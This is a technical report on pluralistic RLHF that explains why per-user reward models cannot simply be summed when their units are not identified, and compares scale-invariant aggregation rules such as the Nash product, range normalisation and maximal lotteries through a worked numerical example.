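# Scale-invariant rules for combining per-user reward models

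## Why can users' reward models not simply be added up?

Developers usually finish training a language model by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use these choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives each answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard version fits one reward model to everyone's choices. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, when people disagree, fitting that model also determines how much each person's preferences count.

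Another option is to fit a per-user reward model, a function that scores responses for one person (or one group) and is learned from their feedback. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) writes rᵢ(x, y) for the score that user i's model gives to response y on prompt x, and learns it from that user's comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) does much the same, setting aside some of each user's comparisons to work out what that user likes.

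Per-user reward models represent disagreement between users, but they don't resolve it. If one system has to serve everybody, it still needs a rule that turns many reward functions into one way of behaving. Adding up the rewards gives a result that depends on the units of each user's reward, which nobody has measured. A scale-invariant rule gives the same result whatever those units are.

The rules in this report belong to pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make AI systems answer to people whose values differ, without treating the difference as error. Some work in this field avoids collective choice by adapting to each user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that infers from a few comparisons what sort of user it is facing and adapts its behaviour to that user. One of the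 paper's examples is a robot putting away dishes in somebody's own kitchen, where this is plainly the right approach. The rules in this report are for cases where all users share one policy, such as a default answer for strangers or a reply that a whole group will read. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) call this problem *Policy Aggregation*, in a paper of that name.

### Policies, values and the sum

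A policy is a rule, possibly random, that says how a system responds in each situation. A language model is one: given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. The value of a policy to a user is the average reward that the user's reward model assigns to what the policy does, taken over the prompts that come in and the responses that the policy produces. Training starts from a reference policy, the model before preference training, and normally stays near it. The usual objective is

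average reward − τ · KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ sets the price of moving away.

When that objective has to cover many users, the common approach is to maximise the sum of their utilities, as *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes. Halpern and colleagues use the average over people and call it utilitarian welfare. For a fixed group of people, the sum and the average rank all policies the same way.

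Take one prompt, two users and five possible responses. Response D is a refusal and E is what the current model usually says.

| Response | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ben's rewards tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 11 | 19 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| D (refusal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E (usual answer) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

A policy can also mix options. One that gives A half the time and C the other half is worth 6 to Ana and 4 to Ben, so B is better than this mixture for Ana and no worse for Ben. Under the sum, a mixture never scores higher than its best part, because its total is the average of its parts' totals.

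The sum picks A, with 12 against 11 for B and 8 for C. If we multiply all of Ben's rewards by 3, Ben still likes C best, then B, E, A, and finally the refusal. Ben also makes the same choices between mixtures, because each mixture's average reward triples too. But the sum now picks C, with 20 against 19 for B and 16 for A.

Changing the multiplier alone can make any of the three serious candidates win. If the multiplier is k, A totals 10 + 2k, B totals 7 + 4k and C totals 2 + 6k, so A wins when k is below 1.5, B wins between 1.5 and 2.5, and C wins above 2.5. Alamdari and colleagues make the same objection to summing, using a doubling as their example. Here, doubling (k = 2) makes B win with 15, against 14 for each of the others.

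Adding a constant to one user's rewards, unlike rescaling them, does not change the ranking. If 100 is added to every reward in Ben's column, the totals for A, B and C become 112, 111 and 108, and A still comes first. Summing therefore works without knowing each user's zero point, but only if the units are known. Some other rules also need the zero point, particularly those that count each user's gains from a baseline.

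All this would be a curiosity if the data told us what k is.

### What one person's choices reveal

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers response a to response b depend only on the gap between their rewards:

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

When two options have equal rewards, a user is equally likely to choose either. If one option's reward is higher by 1, the user chooses it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95% of the time. Fitting a reward model means finding the rewards that make the user's observed choices most likely.

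Adding a constant c to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, because (r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c) = r(a) − r(b). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise data identify only these differences. Comparisons therefore can't determine the zero point of a user's reward scale, however many are collected. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, since users compare answers to the same prompt.

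The formula does appear to fix the multiplier. In the table, Ben's gap between E and A is 1, so he should pick E over A about 73% of the time. If his rewards were tripled, the gap would be 3 and he should pick E about 95% of the time. With enough of Ben's choices, we could tell the two cases apart. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They show that the data determine the scale of the rewards if comparisons are unlimited and the noise is exactly of the Bradley–Terry kind.

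Their theorem takes the level of noise as known, however. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that makes the noise level explicit:

P(a over b) = σ(β · (r(a) − r(b))).

Here β measures how closely a person's choices follow their own rewards. A careful chooser has a high β, while a tired or distracted one has a low β. Only the product of β and r enters the formula, so Ben with β = 3 and the rewards in the table makes the same choices, with the same frequencies, as he would with β = 1 and tripled rewards. His choices therefore can't show whether he is careful or cares three times as much. Ordinary fitting sets β to 1 for everyone, so it treats all consistency as strength of feeling. Adding up reward models fitted this way gives people who pay attention while labelling more say than those who don't.

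It is reasonable to treat one person's more consistent choices as a sign of stronger preferences, since people dither over things that matter little to them. If Ben picks C over A 98% of the time and E over A 73% of the time, the first gap in reward is presumably bigger for Ben. But comparing Ben's gaps with Ana's in this way requires that the two be equally noisy, and there is little reason to expect that. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 cases in PRISM, a public dataset of people rating language models' answers, in which the same person scored the identical response to the identical prompt 15 to 90 points apart on different occasions. The search looked only for gaps of at least 15 points, so the count doesn't measure how common such lapses are, but it does show that some inconsistency is just noise rather than a sign of weak preference. Skalse and colleagues also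 warn that choice frequencies reveal the size of reward gaps because of the particular shape of Bradley–Terry noise, and would not do so under many other kinds of noise.

Economists who estimate consumers' tastes from their choices ran into this problem before machine learning researchers. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* reports an argument that much of the apparent variety in tastes is a scale effect, meaning that some consumers choose more randomly than others. *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?* accepts that people differ in scale but calls attempts to separate it from taste misguided. Davis, Burton and Kragt use data from two choice experiments in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* to show that reported estimates change with arbitrary normalisation decisions. Current work still fixes the scale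 by hand. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much weight agents in three games give to money, inequality and the environment. It has to bound those weights in advance because their overall size is otherwise confounded with the precision of the agents' decisions.

Other sources of data lack even this ambiguous clue. Suppose a developer infers Ben's rewards from his behavior and assumes that he always acts optimally. Under that assumption, there are no mistakes whose frequency could hint at a scale. Tripling all the rewards doesn't change which actions are best for Ben, so any positive multiplier fits his behavior equally well. Skalse and colleagues find that noise-free comparisons also leave the multiplier undetermined.

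Choices between gambles reveal more. Ben is indifferent between B for certain and a fair coin toss between A and C, because 4 is halfway between 2 and 6. Ana is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability 5/8 and C otherwise. These answers fix B's position on each person's scale from C to A, but they determine the rewards only up to a positive affine transformation, meaning multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. Skalse and colleagues extend this classical result, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, to learned rewards. Gambles therefore give each person a complete scale but don't show how Ben's scale compares with Ana's.

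The scale of the rewards matters little for a single user. Doubling the rewards has the same effect on training as halving the penalty weight τ, and developers tune τ anyway. For the same reason, *The Sign Estimator* treats it as enough to recover the users' average utility up to a positive factor. But when there are many users, tuning the single τ can correct only for a factor common to all of them, not for a different factor for each user.

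The problem also arises in practice. Poddar and colleagues found that the reward functions they learned for different users had "vastly different scales", and concluded that such rewards were not directly comparable. (Their example, rewards of 100 and 50 against 50 and 0, shows only a shift of the zero point, whereas the rewards they learned in training differed in scale.) In their simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, policies did better when they replaced the raw rewards with probabilities of being preferred, which lie between 0 and 1 for every user.

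### Asking people for numbers

One could ask people to score answers from 0 to 100 instead of inferring the unit. Everyone would then use the same scale, at least nominally.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested how far this holds on the PRISM data, using 1,394 people who had each given at least six scores. Raj first trained one shared reward model on everybody's preferences and then, for each person, fitted a straight line from the model's output to that person's scores:

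score = slope · (shared reward) + offset + noise.

The offset is the score a person gives to an answer that the shared model puts at zero. The slope is how many points the person's score rises for each unit of shared reward. Because many people gave few ratings, Raj pulled each person's line towards the population average, more strongly for people with fewer ratings. On held-out ratings, the personal lines cut the typical error by 8.58%, from 25.5 points with one line for everyone to 23.3. When Raj fitted each person's line on earlier ratings and tested it on later ones, the error fell by 7.55%, so the differences between people are fairly stable.

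Nearly all of the gain comes from the offsets. Personal offsets alone cut the error by 7.46%, and personal slopes alone by 0.74%. Raj's variance estimate puts the standard deviation of the offsets at about 11 points on the 100-point scale, so people do start from different levels. But adding a constant to one user's scores doesn't change how the summed scores rank the options. Differences in slope would distort the sum, but they are hard to interpret. A rater's slope could be flat because they squeeze all their scores into the middle of the scale, or because their tastes differ from those the shared model has learned. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes to differences in raters' values, and a small part to rating noise. On its own, the study is good evidence that people mean different things by the same score, but only weak evidence about how much their units differ.

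A cleaner design uses calibration questions, which are designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) gave such questions to about 3,350 online respondents in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. Respondents still differed substantially in how they used the scale, and their scale use varied with demographic characteristics. Raj found almost no such link in PRISM, where gender explained under 2% of the variation in offsets and no other characteristic passed the test, so correcting by demographic group is unlikely to be reliable.

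Rescaling every user's rewards to run from 0 to 1 assumes that the distance from worst response to best counts the same for everyone. That may be fair, but the assumption does not come from the comparisons. Much of the theory starts from rewards scaled this way, including the theorems that Halpern and colleagues survey on how much welfare a policy can lose. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) makes the general point from economics that people's utilities are comparable precisely when they can all be expressed in a common unit, and that a planner who meets conditions in the tradition of Kenneth Arrow's theory of social choice will then maximise their sum. Adding up rewards is therefore reasonable when they share a unit, but per-user reward models do not come with one.

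### Three kinds of invariance

A rule that does not use the unit of each user's rewards must give the same answer when that unit changes. How much else it must ignore depends on what the data do not determine about the reward models. The table below defines three requirements of increasing strength. Each lists changes to the reward models that must not affect the answer, and the change may differ from user to user.

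| Requirement | Changes to any one user's rewards that must not alter the collective choice | Example: Ben's rewards for A to E, originally 2, 4, 6, 0, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | Multiplying by a positive number | 6, 12, 18, 0, 9 (times 3) |
| Affine invariance | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | 11, 17, 23, 5, 14 (times 3, plus 5) |
| Ordinal invariance | Any change that preserves the order | 4, 16, 36, 0, 9 (squared) |

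The sum fails all three. With Ana's column as it was, each of the altered versions of Ben's makes C the winner.

Scale invariance is enough when every user's zero is fixed, for instance by agreement that a refusal counts as 0 for everyone. If the zero is as arbitrary as the unit, as it is when rewards are inferred only from choices between gambles, a rule needs affine invariance. Noise-free choices between single responses reveal only how each user ranks them, so a rule based on such choices needs ordinal invariance. A rule that satisfies a later requirement in the table also satisfies the earlier ones.

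The last requirement is ambiguous when policies can randomise. Squaring Ana's rewards for A, B and C changes them from 10, 7 and 2 to 100, 49 and 4, which keeps the three responses in the same order. But it reverses her ranking of two policies, always giving B and tossing a coin between A and C. The coin toss is worth 6 to Ana before squaring, less than B's 7, and 52 afterwards, more than B's 49. An ordinal rule therefore has to specify whether it preserves the order of single responses or of whole policies, since the two can lead to different choices.

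## What can a rule still use once scales are given up?

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that limits what any scale-invariant rule can do. Arrow wanted a procedure that takes each person's ranking of some options and returns one ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists his conditions, which in plain words are:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The procedure returns a ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
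- *Pareto.* If everybody prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* How the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no single person whose preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved that with three or more options no procedure meets all four conditions. Majority voting meets the last three, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, retells Condorcet's classic example. One person ranks three options x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and another z, x, y. Two of the three people prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

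Reward models contain more than rankings. Ben's, for example, places B halfway between A and C. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to procedures that can use this kind of numerical information. He found that it doesn't help if each person's unit and zero are arbitrary.

### From numbers back to rankings

In the running example, responses A and C are worth 10 and 2 to Ana, and 2 and 6 to Ben. Independence, in Sen's version, lets the group ranking of A and C depend only on these four numbers. Affine invariance then requires the ranking to stay the same if we multiply Ben's rewards by 25 and subtract 50, which turns his 2 and 6 into 0 and 100. We can also multiply Ana's by 1/4 and add 0.5, which turns her 10 and 2 into 3 and 1. The ranking still can't change, even though Ana now appears almost indifferent between the two responses and Ben appears to care a great deal.

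Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give the general formula. To turn a user's rewards u and v for two options into u′ and v′, multiply by a and add b, where

a = (v′ − u′) / (v − u) and b = u′ − a·u.

The multiplier a is positive whenever the new pair of rewards is in the same order as the old one, so any pair can be changed into any other pair in the same order. A rule whose result is unaffected by all these changes can depend only on the order. This holds for every user and every pair of options, so the rule is one of the procedures that Arrow's theorem covers.

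Roberts puts the same point more intuitively. Unlike a ranking, a cardinal scale lets us compare differences, such as whether Ben gains as much from A to B as from B to C. That comparison involves three options, but independence lets the rule use information about only two.

The running example leads to a contradiction if we also require the rule to treat both users alike and all responses alike. A rule that uses only the order must then declare a tie whenever Ana prefers one response and Ben the other. Ana prefers A to both B and E, and Ben prefers both B and E to A, so A ties with each of them. In a consistent ranking, B and E then tie as well. But both users rate B above E (7 against 1 for Ana, 4 against 3 for Ben), so the Pareto condition puts B above E. Blackorby and Bossert state the impossibility for any number of people. Arrow's and Sen's theorems are stronger because they replace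 equal treatment with the much weaker requirement that nobody be a dictator. Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler reached a similar result in 1977 for procedures that return a cardinal scale for the group instead of just a ranking.

Sen himself raised an objection to affine invariance in 1977, and Nebel takes it up in *Extensive measurement in social choice*. Tripling Ben's numbers could mean that we now measure his welfare in a smaller unit, or that everything now matters three times as much to him. Affine invariance treats both changes as irrelevant to what the group should do, but only the change of unit is obviously irrelevant. The objection has less force for per-user reward models, because a developer who sees only Ben's choices can't tell which change happened. It still affects how we should read the theorem, though. Roberts distinguishes meaningless information from information that is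 merely unavailable, and notes that unavailable information can sometimes be estimated. If someone finds a credible way to measure users' units, the case for scale-invariant rules weakens.

Until then, a rule has to add something to the four numbers in each comparison, or give up one of Arrow's other demands.

| What the rule adds or gives up | What it can then use | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a fixed baseline | Ratios between a user's gains over the baseline | Nash product |
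| Adds the other available options | Where a response stands among the rest, for each user | Range and variance normalisation, Borda scores, quantile rewards, votes over whole policies |
| Adds both | The share of a user's largest possible gain | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
| Gives up a consistent ranking | Majority comparisons between pairs | Maximal lotteries |

One could also give up the unrestricted domain and assume that users' preferences are similar enough to avoid problematic conflicts, but nobody can guarantee this for a general-purpose language model.

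### Fixing the zero

Suppose everyone agrees that a refusal counts as 0. Each user's multiplier is still arbitrary, but the added constant is now fixed, and the argument above works only if both are arbitrary. Ben's scores of 2 for A and 6 for C can become 1 and 3, or 6 and 18, but not 0 and 100, because C is always worth three times as much to him as A.

Ranking responses by the product of users' rewards uses exactly these ratios. Moving from A to B multiplies Ana's reward by 0.7 and Ben's by 2. The product changes by a factor of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, from 20 to 28, so B ranks above A. If we triple all of Ben's rewards, every response's product triples and the ranking doesn't change.

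Products are also more or less the only possibility. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Weymark and Tsui, 1997) considers rankings that satisfy the Pareto condition, do not depend on each person's multiplier and are continuous, meaning that tiny changes in rewards never change the ranking abruptly. It finds that when all rewards are positive, such a ranking must come from a product in which each person's reward may have its own exponent (a Cobb–Douglas function). This is because tripling Ben's rewards adds log 3 to the logarithm of each. The only continuous rankings unaffected by such shifts for every user come from weighted sums of the logarithms, which are the logarithms of products with exponents. If the rule treats all users alike, the exponents are equal.

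If rewards have arbitrary zeros, a baseline option can also supply the zero. We subtract each user's reward for the baseline from their reward for every other option, which cancels any constant added to all of that user's rewards. The comparison of A with B then depends on the baseline too, so this relaxes independence, but only for that one fixed option. In *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979), Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura studied this case for preferences over gambles, with a baseline that is one of the worst states imaginable for everybody. They showed that Pareto, this relaxed independence, equal treatment and continuity together single out the product of gains over the baseline. John Nash had derived the same formula in 1950 from axioms about bargaining.

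In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) use this result to argue for using the product to allocate public resources such as priority lanes on a motorway. They stress that the conditions cannot be satisfied without the benchmark.

The baseline needs to be a bad outcome for everyone. A refusal meets this requirement in the example because neither user gives any response a negative reward. If we instead measured gains from E, the usual answer, A would be worth 9 to Ana and −1 to Ben, C would be worth 1 and 3, and the refusal would be worth −1 and −3. The refusal's two negative gains would multiply to 3, which equals C's product and is higher than E's 0, although both users prefer E to a refusal.

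Weymark and Tsui prove that once rewards can be negative, the only continuous rankings that satisfy Pareto and don't depend on the multipliers are dictatorships. We can see part of the reason by comparing an option that gives Ana a gain and Ben a loss with one worth 0 to both. Changing the multipliers can make the gain and the loss any size, so the ranking of the two options must be the same for all sizes. They can't tie, because an option with a bigger gain for Ana and a smaller loss for Ben would then also tie with 0, while Pareto requires ranking it above the first option. So either the smallest gain to Ana outweighs any loss to Ben, or the smallest loss to Ben outweighs any gain to Ana. Nash's solution avoids this problem by considering only outcomes that leave nobody below the baseline.

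Rewards of exactly zero cause a smaller problem. An option worth 0 to Ana and 5 to Ben has a product of 0, the same as a refusal, although it is better for Ben and no worse for Ana. Weymark and Tsui find that under the stricter version of Pareto that forbids such ties, the product can still be used only when every reward is strictly positive.

Adding the same large constant to everyone's rewards can remove zeros and negative numbers. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) do this in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, in a method that learns separate rewards for several parties and then maximises the product of those rewards. They point out that the constant cancels out of every comparison a person makes, but its size can change which policy comes out best.

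The running example shows how. If we add c to all rewards, A's product is (10 + c)(2 + c) and B's is (7 + c)(4 + c). B is ahead when c is below 8 and A is ahead when c is above 8. Expanding the product explains the switch:

(a + c)(b + c) = c² + c·(a + b) + a·b.

When c is large, the sum a + b decides the ranking, and the choice of units matters again. With c = 100, A wins, but if we triple Ben's original rewards before adding 100, C wins, as it did under the plain sum. The product is scale-invariant only if the zero means something to the users.

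### Reading the scale off the options

The other way to add information is to let the remaining options set each user's scale. Range normalisation replaces a user's reward r with

(r − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward),

so that the user's worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. Adding up these scores gives a rule that economists call relative utilitarianism. Tripling Ben's rewards triples the top and the bottom of the fraction, so his scores stay the same. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, shows that the rule meets all of Sen's conditions except independence.

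A sixth response, F, illustrates the drawback of this. It reveals something private about Ben and is worth −6 to him and 0 to Ana.

| Response | Ana | Ben without F | Sum without F | Ben with F | Sum with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 0.83 | 1.53 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| D (refusal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
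| E (usual answer) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| F | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Adding F doubles Ben's range from 6 to 12, which halves every difference between his other normalized scores. His preference for B over A now counts for 0.17 instead of 0.33, and the winner changes from B to A, even though nobody would choose F or has changed their mind about A or B. A language model can in principle produce any text, so there is nearly always a worse answer for somebody, and the developer has to decide which responses count. Fixing that list in advance would help. Baccelli points out that relative utilitarianism respects a weaker form of independence, in which the ranking of two options depends on those two and the size of each person's range.

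Variance normalisation divides each user's rewards by their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. An extreme option has less influence here if there are many others, but it still matters. If the responses are weighted equally, the standard deviation without F is about 3.8 for Ana and 2 for Ben, and B wins. Adding F raises Ben's to about 3.8 while Ana's stays about the same, and A wins. The rule also needs a weight for each option, so adding near-copies of a response can change the result.

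Neither method requires knowing how Ben's unit compares with Ana's, but both still compare the two people. Baccelli argues that every way around Arrow's theorem relies on some comparison between people, whether of their welfare or of other facts about them. The position of B on each user's range, 0.70 of the way up for Ana and 0.67 for Ben, doesn't depend on anyone's units, but independence had prevented the rule from using it. Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had earlier dismissed the claim that collective choice needs some comparison between people as not very profound, since even picking a dictator involves one. Baccelli's version is still useful for choosing between rules. Someone who proposes range normalisation has to defend treating people's ranges as equal, and can't call the rule neutral just because it doesn't refer to units.

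### Giving up the ranking

A developer who has to pick one policy may not need a full ranking. Majority comparisons use no scale, and the result for each pair depends only on people's preferences between those two options. But majority preferences can form a cycle, as in Condorcet's example. If the rule picks x there, two of the three people prefer z, and any other pick also loses to some option by two to one.

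Choosing by lottery avoids this problem. In Condorcet's example, giving each option a one-in-three chance treats all three people alike. This is also a maximal lottery, meaning that no other lottery beats it in expected majority comparisons. A language model can implement such a lottery directly because its policy already assigns probabilities to responses.

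## How does maximising the product of users' gains work?

Write Vᵢ(π) for the value of policy π to user i, and dᵢ for the value of the baseline to the same user. The rule chooses the policy that maximises

∏ᵢ (Vᵢ(π) − dᵢ)

among the policies that leave nobody below the baseline. In the running example, with the refusal as the baseline, dᵢ is 0 for both users. The products for A, B and C are 20, 28 and 12, and E's is 3, so B wins.

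Suppose we multiply each user's rewards by a positive number aᵢ and add a constant bᵢ, both different for each user. The baseline is an outcome like any other, so its value changes in the same way:

∏ᵢ [(aᵢVᵢ + bᵢ) − (aᵢdᵢ + bᵢ)] = (∏ᵢ aᵢ) · ∏ᵢ (Vᵢ − dᵢ).

The constants bᵢ cancel, and the multipliers combine into one factor that is the same for every policy. But if dᵢ is a fixed number set by hand, it doesn't change with the rewards, so bᵢ stays in the formula.

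Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, call the product scale invariant and conclude that nobody needs to tune the relative scales of users' rewards. Alamdari and colleagues cite that work among methods that are not invariant to affine transformations. Both are right, because Fan and colleagues multiply the rewards themselves, which amounts to setting every dᵢ to 0. Multiplying all of a user's rewards by a positive constant then leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding a constant can change it. If all of Ben's rewards go up by 3, including the one for the refusal, their version ranks A above B, by 50 to 49. Subtracting the refusal's new value of 3 from Ben's rewards returns the products to 20 for A and 28 for B, so B ranks first again.

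Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, also leave out the baseline. They extend Kaneko and Nakamura's result to policies, proving that the product is the only measure, up to relabelling, that meets four axioms. One axiom requires the comparison of two policies to depend only on the ratio of their values to each user. Such ratios need a zero point, which they set by assuming that all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

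### Nash's argument

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people should expect to get from a negotiation. Each has a utility scale derived from choices between gambles, and both know what happens if they fail to agree. Nash sets the utility of that outcome to zero for both people, so the only arbitrary choice left is the positive number by which each scale is multiplied. Each possible agreement is a point on a graph, with one person's gain on each axis. The two can also agree to a lottery between two agreements, with any odds, so they can reach every point on the line between them.

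Nash numbers three conditions on the chosen point and builds a fourth, scale invariance, into the set-up. *S2T-RLHF* (2026), which borrows the solution to assign credit within a model's response, lists all four:

- *Pareto efficiency.* No other available point is better for both people.
- *Symmetry.* If swapping the two people leaves the set of points unchanged, both get the same amount.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If we delete some options but keep the chosen one, it remains the choice.
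- *Scale invariance.* Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number does not change the choice.

Nash's third condition concerns what happens to the winning option when some options are removed, unlike Arrow's condition of the same name, which concerns how a group ranks two options.

The proof is short, and we can show it with the running example. B is the point with the largest product. We divide Ana's rewards by 7 and Ben's by 4, so that B is worth 1 to each of them.

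| Response | Ana ÷ 7 | Ben ÷ 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.43 | 0.50 | 1.93 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| C | 0.29 | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| D (refusal) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E (usual answer) | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

No sum is above 2, so no mixture's sum is either. This follows from (1, 1) having the largest product. If some available point had a sum above 2, a short step from (1, 1) towards it would raise the product above 1.

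We can now draw a large square that contains all the available points, has one side along the line where the sum is 2, and looks the same when we swap the two people. If every point in the square were available, symmetry would require equal amounts for both people, and efficiency would then pick (1, 1). The real set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) is also the choice there. Undoing the rescaling gives B. The argument already covers mixtures, so B also beats every lottery over the five responses.

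Nash's symmetry condition represents equal bargaining skill, and his theory describes two people who can each refuse a deal. Users of a language model don't negotiate with each other, so a developer may or may not want to impose the axioms. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, object that the proof needs scale invariance, which arguably rules out the comparisons between people that a judgment of fairness requires. A developer with per-user reward models doesn't have those comparisons, so the objection is a weak reason to avoid the rule, though it is a good reason to hesitate before calling the result fair.

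### The weights it implies

In the rescaled table B also wins the plain sum. Maximising the product is the same as maximising its logarithm,

Σᵢ log(Vᵢ(π) − dᵢ),

and the slope of each term is 1/(Vᵢ − dᵢ). Close to the chosen policy, the rule therefore behaves like a weighted sum in which each user's weight is one divided by their gain. At B the weights are 1/7 for Ana and 1/4 for Ben, so 7 of Ana's units trade against 4 of Ben's.

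When Ben's rewards were multiplied by k, the plain sum picked B for any k between 1.5 and 2.5. The Nash rule implies a k of 7/4, or 1.75. If we triple Ben's rewards, his gain at B becomes 12 and his weight falls to 1/12, which cancels the tripling.

The same calculation gives a test for the optimum. If π* is the Nash policy for n users, then every other policy π that leaves nobody below the baseline satisfies

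Σᵢ (Vᵢ(π) − dᵢ) / (Vᵢ(π*) − dᵢ) ≤ n.

In other words, no alternative raises users' gains by a positive percentage on average. Engineers call this proportional fairness and, as Chen and Hooker note, use it to allocate bandwidth and time traffic signals. None of the ratios is negative, so none can be larger than n, and each user gets at least 1/n of the most that any of these policies could give them. With two users that is half, and B gives Ana 70% and Ben 67%. With a million users the guarantee is very weak. Mandal and Gan prove a bound of this kind, comparing the Nash policy with the one that maximises the lowest value.

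Nash's own example shows the effect of the weights. Bill and Jack barter a few possessions, and in the solution Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 from the deal and Jack would gain 4, for a product of 56. When Bill gives it away, they gain 12 and 5, for a product of 60. The sum falls from 18 to 17, but the product rises because Jack's gain grows by a quarter while Bill's shrinks by only a seventh.

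When users' units aren't comparable, the product's weights mean only that equal percentage changes in gains count equally, not that the worse-off get priority. Chen and Hooker place the product in a family of rules with a parameter α, which runs from the sum at α = 0, through the product at α = 1, towards rules that depend only on the worst-off person. One more unit for person i makes up for a loss of (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α units to a better-off person j, where uᵢ and uⱼ are their utilities. At B, Ben has 4 and Ana has 7, so with α = 1 one unit for Ben makes up for a loss of 1.75 of Ana's, which seems to favour Ben because he is worse off. But if we triple the scale of Ben's rewards, he has 12 and Ana appears worse off, although nothing about either of them has changed.

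### Ratios and attitudes to risk

The rule uses the ratios between each user's own gains. Ana's gain from B is 70% of her gain from A, so she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of a refusal. Ben is likewise indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of C and a one-third chance of a refusal.

The ratios therefore include each user's attitude to risk. Suppose Ben ranks the responses as before but is more afraid of ending up with a refusal, so that his rewards are the square roots of the old ones. A, B and C are now worth about 1.41, 2 and 2.45 to him, and the products become 14.1, 14 and 4.9. The best policy, which used to give B every time, now gives A 54% of the time and B 46%. Ben's caution means that he gets A, the response he likes least of the three, more than half the time. Moving from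 A to B used to double his gain over a refusal but now raises it by only 41%, so the rule gives up less of Ana's gain to provide that increase.

It is debatable whether Ben should be worse off for being cautious. If the developer learned Ben's rewards from comparisons instead of gambles, his apparent caution could also come from the noise formula.

### One product overall or one for each prompt

A language model answers many prompts. We can take the product separately for each prompt, or average each user's rewards over all prompts and then take one product.

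Suppose two prompts are equally common, and a refusal is worth 0 to both users on each. On prompt 1, Ana's favourite response is worth 9 to Ana and nothing to Ben, while Ben's favourite is worth 1 to Ben and nothing to Ana. On prompt 2, the 9 and the 1 are swapped. If the policy gives Ana's favourite on prompt 1 with probability p and Ben's otherwise, the product of their expected gains on that prompt is 9p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. Ana then gets 4.5 on average and Ben 0.5. On prompt 2, Ana gets 0.5 and Ben 4.5, so each user totals 5 over the two prompts.

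With one overall product, the best policy always gives Ana's favourite on prompt 1 and Ben's on prompt 2. Each user totals 9.

The separate products lose so much because each is scale-invariant on its own prompt. The 9 in 9p(1 − p) doesn't affect the best p, so the rule can't reflect that prompt 1 matters far more to Ana than prompt 2 does. The overall product lets users trade what matters little to them for what matters a lot, but it requires each user's unit to stay the same from prompt to prompt. Ana's unit still doesn't have to match Ben's. Each user's zero can also vary between prompts, because subtracting the baseline's reward on each prompt removes that prompt's constant.

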